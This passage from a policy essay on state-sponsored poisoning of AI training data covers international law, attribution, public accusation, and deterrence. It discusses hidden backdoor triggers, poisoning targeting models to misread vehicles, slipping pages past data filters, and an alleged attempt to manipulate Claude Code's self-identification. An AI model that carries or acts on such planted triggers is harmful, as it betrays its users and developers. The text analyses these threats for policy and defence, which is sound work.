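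Governments also have reasons to keep the rules loose. Kurosaki's paradox is that states which want freedom to operate in foreign networks leave their own AI systems with less legal protection. An American administration that took Conti's advice and poisoned foreign military data would have little interest in a strict rule. States have still not settled when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that their practice and their beliefs about what the law requires would settle the question, as Visek (2025) recounts in *International Law and Cyberspace*.

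### A duty to stop others

A victim that can't prove who ordered the poisoning may be able to argue that the state should have stopped it. This duty of due diligence is based in large part on the Corfu Channel case, in which a minefield in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice (1949) never found out who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible for the damage because Albania knew about the mines and did not warn the ships.

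CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* includes the African Union's position that every state must exercise due diligence to prevent other states or private groups from using its territory for acts such as unlawful intervention. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands also accept a duty of this kind in cyberspace. Britain doubts that state practice has yet established a specific rule for cyberspace.

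For the volunteers whom the minister praised, the victim would have a more promising claim under due diligence than under Article 11. If the victim sent the government a list of the accounts and asked it to act, the government could no longer plead ignorance. But the duty covers only acts that violate the victim's rights. The government probably had to try to stop the volunteers if they broke into a developer's servers, but it may have had no such duty if they only published falsehoods.

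A state's duty to prevent can extend to acts by people it does not control. Serbia did not control the killers at Srebrenica, but it had great influence over them and did nothing, so the International Court of Justice found that it had violated its obligation to prevent genocide. That obligation comes from the Genocide Convention, and no equivalent treaty covers data poisoning.

### Lies on one's own website

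If a ministry openly publishes 250 false articles on its own website, hoping that foreign developers will train models on them, the act is undoubtedly the state's, but it is much less clear what rule it breaks.

The ministry hasn't entered anyone's network, so it hasn't broken the rule against unauthorised access. France might still have an argument, because its 2019 position also covers effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means. But a foreign newspaper's website also produces effects in France, and if every effect counted, ordinary propaganda would be unlawful, even though international law has no general ban on governments lying.

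Intervention is the best remaining argument, and its strength depends on what the lies are about. Wright's examples of unlawful intervention include manipulating an electoral system to change a result. Articles designed to make chatbots give voters the wrong polling date come fairly close to this, but articles designed to make chatbots praise the ministry's president do not, because they try to persuade people and leave them free to disagree. The African Union adds that attempted coercion is unlawful even if it fails, so on its view the victim would still have to show what the articles were for, but not that any model learned the false date.

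A hidden trigger might make the purpose easier to prove and would help answer the objection that the developer chose to collect the page. No court has ruled on either point. Under current law, publishing false text for crawlers to collect is probably lawful in most cases, with exceptions for elections, essential public services and anything likely to cause deaths.

### Once a war has started

In an armed conflict, deceptions aimed at the enemy's military, known as ruses, are usually legal. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Poisoning data so that an enemy's drones mistake tanks for trucks is a modern form of camouflage. Breaking into the enemy's military network to do this would be no more objectionable, because peacetime arguments about sovereignty matter little between states already at war.

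The law limits ruses by banning perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies after leading them to believe that the law protects someone. Suppose an army teaches the other side's model that vehicles with a certain mark are ambulances, then attacks in armoured vehicles that carry the mark. A human gunner who held fire because of a false red cross would be a victim of perfidy. It is uncertain whether a machine can also be a victim, because perfidy involves betraying trust and a machine does not trust anyone.

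Poisoning can also count as an attack if the poisoner should expect it to cause injury or damage. The usual rules then require the poisoner to aim at a military target, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. These rules could forbid an operation that makes an enemy's targeting system worse at telling army lorries from buses.

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White argues that the main legal gap is before war begins. An attacker has to poison data well before anyone uses the model, often before the war. The law of armed conflict doesn't apply then, and the outbreak of war doesn't make it apply retrospectively. Datasets also have both civilian and military uses, so data poisoned to disrupt a targeting system may end up in a hospital's system.

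White suggests turning to the Martens Clause, a provision under which principles of humanity protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Most lawyers think it applies only in war, and White concedes that extending it to peacetime would not produce detailed rules. The clause may give a government good reason to show restraint, but a victim could hardly base a claim on it.

### What a court would want to see

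The articles on state responsibility do not cover proof. The Corfu Channel judgment is the best guide to it, partly because Britain made three accusations of different strengths.

Britain accused Albania of laying the mines, but offered no evidence for this, and the International Court of Justice spent little time on it. Britain also accused Albania of arranging for Yugoslavia to lay them. A witness, Kovacic, said he had seen crews loading mines onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. Britain added that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with mines of that type, and that Yugoslavia and Albania were close allies. The judges sent naval experts to the Yugoslav port to check, and were still not satisfied. Kovacic's own observations did not show where the mines went, nobody had proved that Yugoslavia owned such mines, and the two governments' treaty of friendship did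 not show that they had committed a crime together.

An accuser in a poisoning case might easily have the same three things: a witness near the operation, a technique people associate with one country, and a government friendly with the suspect.

The judges accepted only the accusation that Albania must have known about the mines. They refused to infer this knowledge merely from the mines' presence in Albanian waters. But they recognised that a victim often can't get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so they allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

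Albania kept a close watch on the channel. Its forces had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. When Britain cleared the mines that November, Albania protested angrily about the British ships but not about the mining of its waters. The court's experts tested the view from the coast and concluded that a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying.

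A victim of poisoning could use the same reasoning if the vendor's contracts and bank records are in the accused state and its government refuses to hand them over. The reasoning helps less with the training corpus, because a developer in the victim's own country or a third one usually holds it, and the accused government can't be blamed for withholding what it never had. The government's knowledge would also be harder to infer, because a large country may host millions of websites that no official has read, whereas Albania was guarding one narrow channel.

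A victim state does not always benefit when the accused state withholds evidence. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Serbia gave the International Court of Justice redacted copies of its Supreme Defence Council's papers, and the majority turned down Bosnia's requests for the full text. Judge Al-Khasawneh, who dissented, thought the court should have demanded the full papers or drawn inferences more freely.

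The standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the charge. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that it was attributable to a state. For the lesser charge of failing to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the allegation. Nobody knows what standard it would apply to a case about a biased chatbot, but the marketing-firm case would fail under any plausible one, because the whole account had only a 30% chance of being right.

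### When a state is its own judge

Most accusations will never reach a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so the victim's government has to judge the evidence itself. Egan (2016), in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace*, set out the American view that a state making this judgment must act reasonably but need not be absolutely certain.

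Egan also said that international law doesn't require a state to reveal its evidence before it responds. Wright took the same position for Britain in 2018, adding that a state has no general duty to accuse anyone publicly and that Britain sometimes raises an attack only with the country concerned. The UN's norms on making accusations are voluntary, so they impose neither duty. A government can therefore lawfully keep its informants secret, but secrecy doesn't protect it if its conclusion is wrong.

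That risk matters most with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending an aviation treaty or disrupting a ministry's servers, but which a victim may use to make another state stop a wrongful act or repair the damage. They come with strict conditions:

- The other state must actually have committed a wrongful act against the victim.
- The victim must direct its response at that state, without force and in proportion to the injury.
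- The aim must be to obtain compliance, not to punish.
- The victim must normally first ask the other state to comply, and offer to negotiate.

Britain rejects part of the last condition. Wright said the country need not always give notice when responding to a covert intrusion, because a warning could expose sensitive capabilities. The response also need not be a cyber operation.

Under the articles on state responsibility, a government that takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the facts is responsible if that assessment is wrong, even if the mistake was sincere. If the vendor turns out to have been working for somebody else, the victim has broken its obligations to an innocent state and may owe it compensation. The same is true if the victim identified the right ministry but the poisoning broke no rule of international law. A government that is 90% sure of the culprit, and 70%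 sure that the culprit's act was unlawful, has only a 63% chance of being entitled to take countermeasures.

A country's earlier legal positions can also limit its choices. Kurosaki discusses a military trial that Britain hosted in April 2023, in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and retrained their AI models in flight. If an enemy had slipped poisoned data into that network, Britain could not have called it a violation of sovereignty, because it denies that such a rule exists. Unless it could identify another breach of international law, it would have had no right to take countermeasures.

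A government can expel another state's diplomats or cut off voluntary aid to it without a legal finding against that state. Lawyers call such steps retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful in any case. A government can therefore take them on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

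## Deciding whether to accuse a state in public

A government that believes another state has poisoned a model can keep that to itself, or it can choose whom to tell and how much to say. The evidence it needs depends on that choice. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of exposure.

| Option | What the government gains | Evidence it needs | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | It can keep watching the operator | None | Nothing, but other developers may collect the same pages |
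| Protest privately | The operation may stop without a public quarrel | Enough to show the other side that it knows | That it has noticed |
| Warn industry, naming nobody | Developers can remove the bad data | Good evidence about the data | Which pages or accounts it has found |
| Name a company | Hosts, banks and customers may drop the company | Good evidence about the operator | Some of how it traced the operator |
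| Name a state | The public and other governments know whom it blames | Evidence of orders, payment or control | Hints about its spies, and an easy way to back down |
| Indict or sanction | It can arrest travellers or freeze assets | For an indictment, evidence fit for a court | Much of the case, if a defendant ever appears |
| Accuse jointly with allies | The charge looks less like one country's grudge | Enough to persuade each ally's analysts | Secret evidence, to several foreign governments |

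Prosecutors can also indict someone without accusing a government. In a 2024 case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Private protests have become a little easier. In 2021, United Nations experts recommended that a victim notify the state where the activity originates, and that this state acknowledge the notice, which does not imply agreeing with it. Governments now also share a directory of officials to contact, which came out of UN talks that ended in 2025 (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). But if the other government is the culprit, a protest gives it time to take down the poisoned pages, so the victim should save copies first.

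How sure a government needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a correct accusation does an amount of good B and a wrong one does an amount of harm C. If p is the probability that the accusation is right, then making it beats silence on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly accusing a state does four times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, a government needs to be more than 80% sure before making one. If a mistaken warning to industry does only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, being 20% sure is enough to issue it. In the marketing-firm case, the investigators were 72% sure that somebody had poisoned the model with these pages, 50% sure that the firm had placed them, and 30% sure of the whole account, including the suspected government's part. They should warn industry, because 72% is well above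 the 20% threshold. Naming the firm at 50% would be a gamble, and naming the government at 30% would be reckless because that is far below the 80% needed.

The risk of a mistake also grows with each accusation. A government that makes ten separate accusations, each with an 80% chance of being right, has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong, and every state it accuses afterwards will cite that mistake.

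### Evidence that is costly to publish

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators can publish fingerprints of the malware and the addresses of the attackers' servers. Other security firms can check these against their own records, and publishing them does the victim little harm. In a poisoning case, the best evidence is usually something its owner badly wants to keep private.

The first problem is that the developer would have to let outsiders examine its training data to prove that it trained on the 240 false pages. Competitors would want to see that data, and so would lawyers for anyone whose copyrighted work is in it.

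A cryptographic method called a Merkle tree lets a developer prove that a page was in its training corpus while keeping the other documents secret. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every document, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove later that the page was included, it reveals the page and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. Anyone can then check that these combine to produce the published hash. The tree for a billion documents has about 30 levels, so the revealed hashes take up less than a kilobyte. But the developer must have published the final hash before the dispute began, and the proof doesn't show that the page changed the model's behaviour. To establish that, outsiders would still need access to the corpus or someone they trust who has seen it.

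The second problem is that publishing the evidence can help other attackers. The quickest way to convince the public that a model has a backdoor would be to publish the trigger and let people try it, but that would also give the trigger to anyone who wants to misuse the model. A software company can often fix a flaw before explaining it, but a model developer may need months to train a clean model, and it can't recall existing copies if the parameters are free to download. Explaining how the poisoned pages got past the developer's filter would also show future attackers how to get past it.

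An agency that publishes an intercepted order may lose the source it came from. Secret evidence matters more in a poisoning case than in most intrusions because the public evidence is so thin. Without the intercept, the government may have little to show except some strange web pages and a state that benefited from the poisoning.

The government wants to make the accusation, but the developer would have to expose its training corpus and admit that its filter failed. A developer that has just assured its customers that a model is safe has little reason to help prove that it isn't.

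### The American advisory on distillation

No government appears to have published a full accusation of data poisoning that would show how governments handle these choices. The closest recent example concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation differs from poisoning because it takes information out of someone else's model instead of putting bad information in.

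The American accusations became more specific during 2026. Early in the year, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. In April the White House warned industry in a memo that blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" (quoted by PC Gamer), but did not name them. Its author, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, also promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, Security Management reported.

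On 8 September three American agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around American firms' regional restrictions by using grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

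The agencies are much more careful about the Chinese government, writing only that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". American officials have described China's role differently when they were arguing for something else.

| Date | Subject | Wording | What it claims about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Spying on networks worldwide | "State-sponsored" | It backs the hackers |
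| April 2026 | Distillation | "principally based in China" | Nothing |
| August 2026 | The hacking group QTFY | "China-linked" | Some connection, of an unstated kind |
| September 2026 | Distillation | "Likely with Chinese government awareness" | It probably knew |

The first wording comes from the advisory that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued with foreign partners. The third is in a warning that NSA (2026) issued with the FBI and a military cyber unit.

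"Awareness" is a weak claim, because officials can be aware of something that they did not order, pay for or even like. If the agencies use "likely" as American intelligence analysts must, it means a probability of 55% to 80%, which leaves a real chance that the government did not know. It is also unclear what the government supposedly knew. In the summary, the phrase refers to the extraction itself, but in the section on attribution, the agencies say that the Chinese AI sector turned to a strategy of distillation, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". An official could have learned of that strategy at a trade conference without knowing about the transfer stations.

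The wording also avoids a legal claim. Knowing about a company's conduct does not make that conduct the state's own, as instructing, directing or controlling it would. Knowledge can matter if a state lets people use its territory to violate another state's rights, as Albania did with the mines. But the agencies say the companies broke American firms' terms of use, which are private contracts.

Specific details make an accusation more convincing, but they also let critics check it. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of those models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after that period, at the end of September 2025. The error is probably a careless date and hardly clears DeepSeek, but a vaguer accusation would have avoided it.

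The advisory also shows that defenders reveal detection methods when they warn industry. The agencies tell companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. A distiller who reads this can start slowly and spread the work over more accounts.

The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that copying brings them less benefit. That could mean only leaving out useful reasoning. But if a company deliberately put errors into answers that it expected a Chinese developer to train on, it would be corrupting training data to make a model worse. If a Chinese model then behaved oddly, China could accuse American companies of data poisoning and cite the three agencies' advice as evidence that the government encouraged it.

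### How China replied

China responded the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who credited China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation.

The commerce ministry was blunter. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), it called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

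This reply combines two defences that don't fit together very well, since there is little need to deny distillation if it is normal and harmless. A government accused of poisoning could likewise say that its contractors never targeted AI models and that publishing news online is legal anyway.

Chen and Li, who write for the state-run *Global Times*, add that the advisory gave no evidence. That is slightly overstated, since the advisory gave dates, model names and methods, which are specific claims that the companies could answer. But the complaint is partly fair, because the American firms presumably have account records and payment details that would let an outsider check the accusation.

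An accusation of poisoning would be harder to make because the developer might have no such records. The suspected distillers were customers of the American companies and sent them millions of requests, whereas somebody who posts poisoned text on the web may never contact the developer. Even with the better evidence of distillation, the three agencies alleged only "awareness".

They may have stopped there because their evidence went no further. Another possible reason is that, as Chan notes, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month, with AI governance expected on the agenda. It is easier to negotiate with a government accused of knowing about something than with one accused of ordering it. No public evidence shows that the summit influenced the wording.

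### What governments have agreed about accusations

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should use information technology. Under norm 13(b), states dealing with an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The group also said that accusations against states should be substantiated.

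A second group of United Nations experts repeated this in 2021 and added guidance on what to consider: an incident's technical features, its scale and impact, its bearing on international peace, and the results of talks between the states concerned. The group also warned that an activity's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In the marketing-firm case, the accuser would therefore need more evidence than the firm's location, and should ask the suspected government about the firm before going public. The group did not say how much evidence is enough or who should see it.

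The next round of talks, in a working group open to all UN members, ran from 2021 to 2025. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) contains the group's final report, which members adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025. They reaffirmed the 2015 and 2021 reports, but Kastelic notes that the final report leaves out their rather polarised discussions on attribution.

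Russia told the working group that accusations "must be proven and substantiated by undisputable technical facts". Kastelic points out that "must" turns a voluntary expectation into something like a legal duty. Vietnam wanted agreed technical standards for attribution, and Iran wanted a special body of law. The United States, Germany, France and Switzerland were among the countries that defended a state's right to attribute an attack independently, or explained their view of that right. In practice, Western governments choose how much evidence to publish, because they hold that the law does not require them to publish any.

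Russia's standard would rule out nearly every accusation. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attribution into technical, legal and political parts. Technical facts can show which server hosted a page but not why an official paid for it, and a government can always dispute them. In a poisoning case, most of these facts would also be in a private company's corpus, where outsiders couldn't check them.

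Western practice has a different weakness, which is that everyone else has to trust the accuser. Russia and China are often accused, so they have an obvious interest in raising the standard of proof, but a neutral country that has seen no evidence also has good reason to want some. A reasonable compromise would be for the accuser to publish the technical evidence in enough detail for outsiders to test it, and to say which conclusions rest on secret intelligence.

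A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has taken over from the working group. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the forum's first full meeting, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, which covered the voluntary norms and international law. The forum's members still disagree over whether to apply the existing norms or write new, binding rules.

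### An independent investigator

States could get around the problem of trust by letting somebody else investigate. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts, from companies and universities among others, that would investigate major cyber incidents and publish its findings. Governments would not be members. China, Cuba and Pakistan also asked for an impartial international mechanism during the UN talks, according to Kastelic, though they would presumably expect governments to have more say in it.

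The main objection to an international attribution body is that it may not get the evidence it needs. The hardest cases depend on secret intelligence, which governments are unlikely to share with a committee that includes foreigners, and the accused state can refuse to cooperate. If governments run the body, the accused state and its allies can block its findings or dispute its membership. If companies run it, an American cloud provider may end up judging an attack on a competitor. A body with no power to punish anyone may also spend a year reaching a conclusion that the accused state ignores.

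Those objections are strong when the question is which government gave the order, but much weaker when it is whether somebody poisoned the model or which data did it. Investigators can answer the last two questions without spies, but they need to see the corpus. A developer that would never publish its corpus might show it to a few experts under a confidentiality agreement. The experts could repeat the data tracing, test versions of the model trained with and without the suspect pages, and announce only the result.

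An independent body for poisoning cases should therefore probably stop at the technical findings and leave the accusation to governments. In the marketing-firm case, it might raise confidence that somebody poisoned the model with these pages from 72% to near certainty. If the other two estimates stayed the same, the probability of the whole account would rise only to about 42% (0.7 × 0.6), but the accuser would no longer have to persuade the world that an attack had happened.

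### Denying what everyone believes

However good the evidence is, the accused government will probably deny the charge. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue from the history of covert action that a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. They think plausible deniability barely existed even in the Cold War. American newspapers described the training camps for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba before it began, and senators toured the Afghan border to see the rebels whom the CIA was secretly arming.

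The government acknowledged none of these operations. Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability. British officials were already making a similar distinction in 1964, between "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, and "deniable" ones, in which there might be decent evidence of it but ministers thought they could get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

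A state can send a message through a covert operation that it hides badly. Britain's operations in Yemen in the 1960s were so visible that President Nasser of Egypt, their target, sent the people running them a Christmas card. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan rebels, because a denial would have taken pressure off the Soviet Union. Britain ended up hinting at more than it was doing.

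Both sides can also avoid a bigger fight by not acknowledging an attack. If either government admits it, the victim's public will demand a response, and the attacker may then feel it has to retaliate. Cormac and Aldrich borrow the term "tacit collusion" for this shared silence. In February 2018, for example, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and the lack of official acknowledgement helped to defuse the crisis.

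In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) doubts that risk calculations explain such behaviour. Duffield argues that governments use covert action mainly to shape stories about threats for the audiences that keep them in power. If so, a denial may work well at home even if it convinces nobody abroad.

The argument needs some adjustment for data poisoning, because most of Cormac and Aldrich's examples are wars and raids, which the target could hardly miss. To signal its resolve with a backdoor, a state would have to let the victim find it. Discovery would usually spoil the attack, although it might be enough if the aim was to make an army distrust its own software.

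Exposure can even help the attacker. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, counted some forgeries as successes even after the Americans had exposed them, because the forgeries still left people uneasy. A government that announces that Russia has poisoned Western chatbots may frighten more users than the poison misled, and may help a Russian contractor impress its funders. Cormac and Aldrich warn that rumours are also dangerous for the attacker, because they are hard to control and can raise tension over time.

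Tacit collusion also has a drawback in poisoning cases that it did not have in Syria. If two governments quietly agree to ignore some poisoned pages, the pages stay on the web, where any other developer can collect them. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation should therefore still warn industry about the data, so that developers can remove it while the other state can go on denying involvement.

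## Deterring attacks when the attacker may never be named

A state that can poison a model, deny it and face no consequences has little reason to stop. Governments try to discourage attacks in two ways. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate against the attacker. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed, and does not refer to an attacker denying responsibility.

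Punishment reaches an attacker only if the victim notices the attack, identifies the right culprit and then responds. The threat therefore works only if

D × A × R × P > G

where D is the chance of detection, A is the chance of correct attribution once the victim has noticed, R is the chance of a response once the victim knows the culprit, P is the penalty and G is the attacker's gain. If the three chances are 30%, 40% and 50%, they multiply to 6%, and the penalty has to be about 17 times the gain. For an attack that nobody could miss, with the same chances of attribution and response, five times the gain would be enough.

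A penalty of 17 times the gain is hard to impose lawfully. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the victim's loss, so if the attacker gains roughly what the victim loses, they fall far short of that penalty. Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, doesn't have this limit, but few governments would seriously damage their relations with a large country over a biased chatbot.

Doubling any one of the three chances halves the penalty needed. The chance of a response depends more on political will than on forensic work, but that may not make it the easiest to raise. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’*, argues that knowing who carried out a cyberattack is not enough to deter the next one, and that the longer analysis this requires discourages states from relying on punishment. If a backdoor goes unnoticed for two years, the officials who ordered it may have retired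 before anyone is ready to respond.

### Suspects who hide behind one another

The formula considers only one attacker and one victim. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may show nothing unusual, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sufficiently sure who attacked.

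How sure the defender is about who attacked depends partly on the evidence and partly on each suspect's usual behaviour. If two countries poison web pages in exactly the same way, and one of them is behind four attacks in five, the defender will be 80% sure that any new attack came from that country. The defender will never be more than 20% sure that the other country is responsible, so that country can carry on attacking. If the first country becomes more aggressive, the second looks even less suspicious and has more reason to attack.

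Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives Titan Rain, a series of break-ins to American military networks in the early 2000s, as an example of the problem. The hackers took specifications for army helicopters, the air force's flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. The trail led to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think a key reason was that China's reputation made it a convenient country for other attackers to hide behind.

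Their model also predicts that an attacker running a false flag will imitate a country that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise. Russian hackers, for example, have used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

Data poisoners can hide among more people than hackers can, because artists, activists and marketers also poison data. A government that uses the activists' methods may become harder to identify as the activists recruit more volunteers.

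The model also changes the basic condition. A state is deterred only by how much attacking raises its risk of punishment. If that risk is 6% when it attacks, but the victim would also punish it 2% of the time when nobody had attacked, the difference is 4 percentage points, and the penalty has to be 25 times the gain. Reducing false alarms therefore always strengthens deterrence in the model. This matters a great deal for poisoning, since most strange behaviour in AI models has innocent causes.

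### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that better detection can weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, the defender is Iran and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It then improves its detection enough to notice every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

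| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran notices | 67% | 100% |
| Saudi attacks that Iran notices | 67% | 67% |
| How sure Iran is when an attack looks Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| How sure Iran is when an attack looks Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| When Iran retaliates | After every attack it notices | Never |
| Chance that Israel takes an opportunity to attack | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia takes one | 50% | 100% |

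Iran now detects more attacks than before but deters neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel. An attack that looked Saudi used to be certain proof that Saudi Arabia was responsible. Now it might be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli, and there are now more of these, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran is no longer sure enough to punish Israel.

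A second example has a single suspect, North Korea. American analysts learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. But when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and the snippet is missing, they now suspect a false alarm and are less willing to respond. In the model, this raises the chance that North Korea attacks from 25% to 33%. Investigators who discovered a distinctive habit in one government's poisoned pages could make the same mistake by treating pages without it as harmless.

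These results depend on the model's parameter values, and better detection often helps. In the model, it always helps if the defender also correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if detection improves without changing how well the defender identifies attackers. It can do harm when it catches more of the attacks that are especially hard to attribute. A scanner that finds planted web pages might do that, since published text leaves few clues about its source.

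It would still be foolish to give up the scanner, because a developer that finds poisoned pages can remove them before the next training run without knowing who wrote them. The model leaves out this benefit and includes only the chance to retaliate.

The practical lesson for governments is to be selective about retaliation. In the model, a defender does best by committing in advance to retaliate more than it would want to at the time, but not after every kind of clue. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may do better to commit to less retaliation. It should also focus on the adversaries that threats are most likely to influence, who may not be the most aggressive. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that hitting back hard after every attack risks punishing the wrong country and starting a much larger conflict.

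Mild penalties can weaken deterrence. A government that is unsure who the culprit is will be tempted to choose a mild response over a severe one, because a mistake would do less harm. Attackers who foresee this have less to fear. A visa ban on a few officials might therefore weaken deterrence if it replaced heavy sanctions, but it would strengthen deterrence if the government would otherwise have done nothing.

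### The case for optimism

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the scales* (2015) that attribution gets better when more is at stake. The victim of a serious attack spends far more on finding the culprit and is more willing to punish it. Ambitious attacks are also usually more complicated, which gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. Lindsay uses this to explain why deterrence works for high-value targets, which are rarely attacked, but mostly fails for low-value ones, where anonymous attacks are common.

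Half of Lindsay's argument applies to data poisoning. If a poisoned model helped to cause a military disaster, the victim's intelligence agencies would look very hard for the culprit. But the poisoning could have been simple, since in tests by Souly and colleagues, larger models took no more documents to poison than smaller ones. Lindsay's argument is stronger when the attacker needs inside access, which leaves more evidence.

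Optimists also point out that an attacker who wants a concession has to ask for it. The demand reveals what the attacker cares about, so the victim can threaten those interests without being certain who the attacker is. That may work against blackmail, but an attacker who secretly poisons a rival's model to make it misjudge tanks makes no demand.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are optimistic for a different reason. In *AI Security Priorities*, they write that the US government generally succeeds in attributing major cyber operations, often to a specific group, and that proving it in public is harder. If so, the 40% chance of attribution in the opening example is too low for the most important cases, and the weak point in deterrence is the chance of a response. But that record comes from hacking and may not carry over to poisoning.

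### A declared American policy

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rate 68 possible projects for improving AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI ranked first for importance, with an average of 46.89 on a scale from −10 to 100. Intelligence sharing with AI companies scored almost as high, at 46.75. A single rating can change the order, because a five out of five counts as 100 points and a four counts as only 10. The published average is consistent with nine raters, four of whom gave the strategy a five. If one of those four had given it a four, it would have dropped to seventh place.

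The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and how many people already work on the problem. It scored 0.18, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security advice. The library needs only a few competent editors, while a deterrence strategy needs agreement among the State Department, the Treasury, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others.

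The proposal calls for an internal document and a short public statement. The internal document, mostly classified, would set out how the government should respond to different kinds of attack, with options including sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The public statement would be deliberately less specific, so that adversaries expect consequences but the government keeps some freedom to choose them. Researchers outside government could first work out which responses suit which attacks, where the president lacks legal authority, and how rivals would interpret each threat. The government and AI companies would also have to agree on their obligations to each other, since private firms own most of the systems at risk.

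Gekker and colleagues acknowledge several tensions. A threat has to be credible but flexible enough to cover unforeseen cases. Announcing that certain AI systems are vital to the nation may also show adversaries which ones to attack. The strategy has to specify how the government will act if the accused state disputes the charge, as it almost certainly will in a poisoning case.

Their examples mostly involve stolen models and attacks on infrastructure. Poisoned text on a public website is a harder case because a government would first have to decide whether publishing it counts as an attack. If the public statement covers only intrusions, an adversary may conclude that poisoning the open web will go unpunished. If it covers false text in general, the government is threatening to punish ordinary propaganda, and nobody will believe it. A sensible middle course would be to name hidden triggers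 and data aimed at military or medical systems.

### Sabotage as the threat

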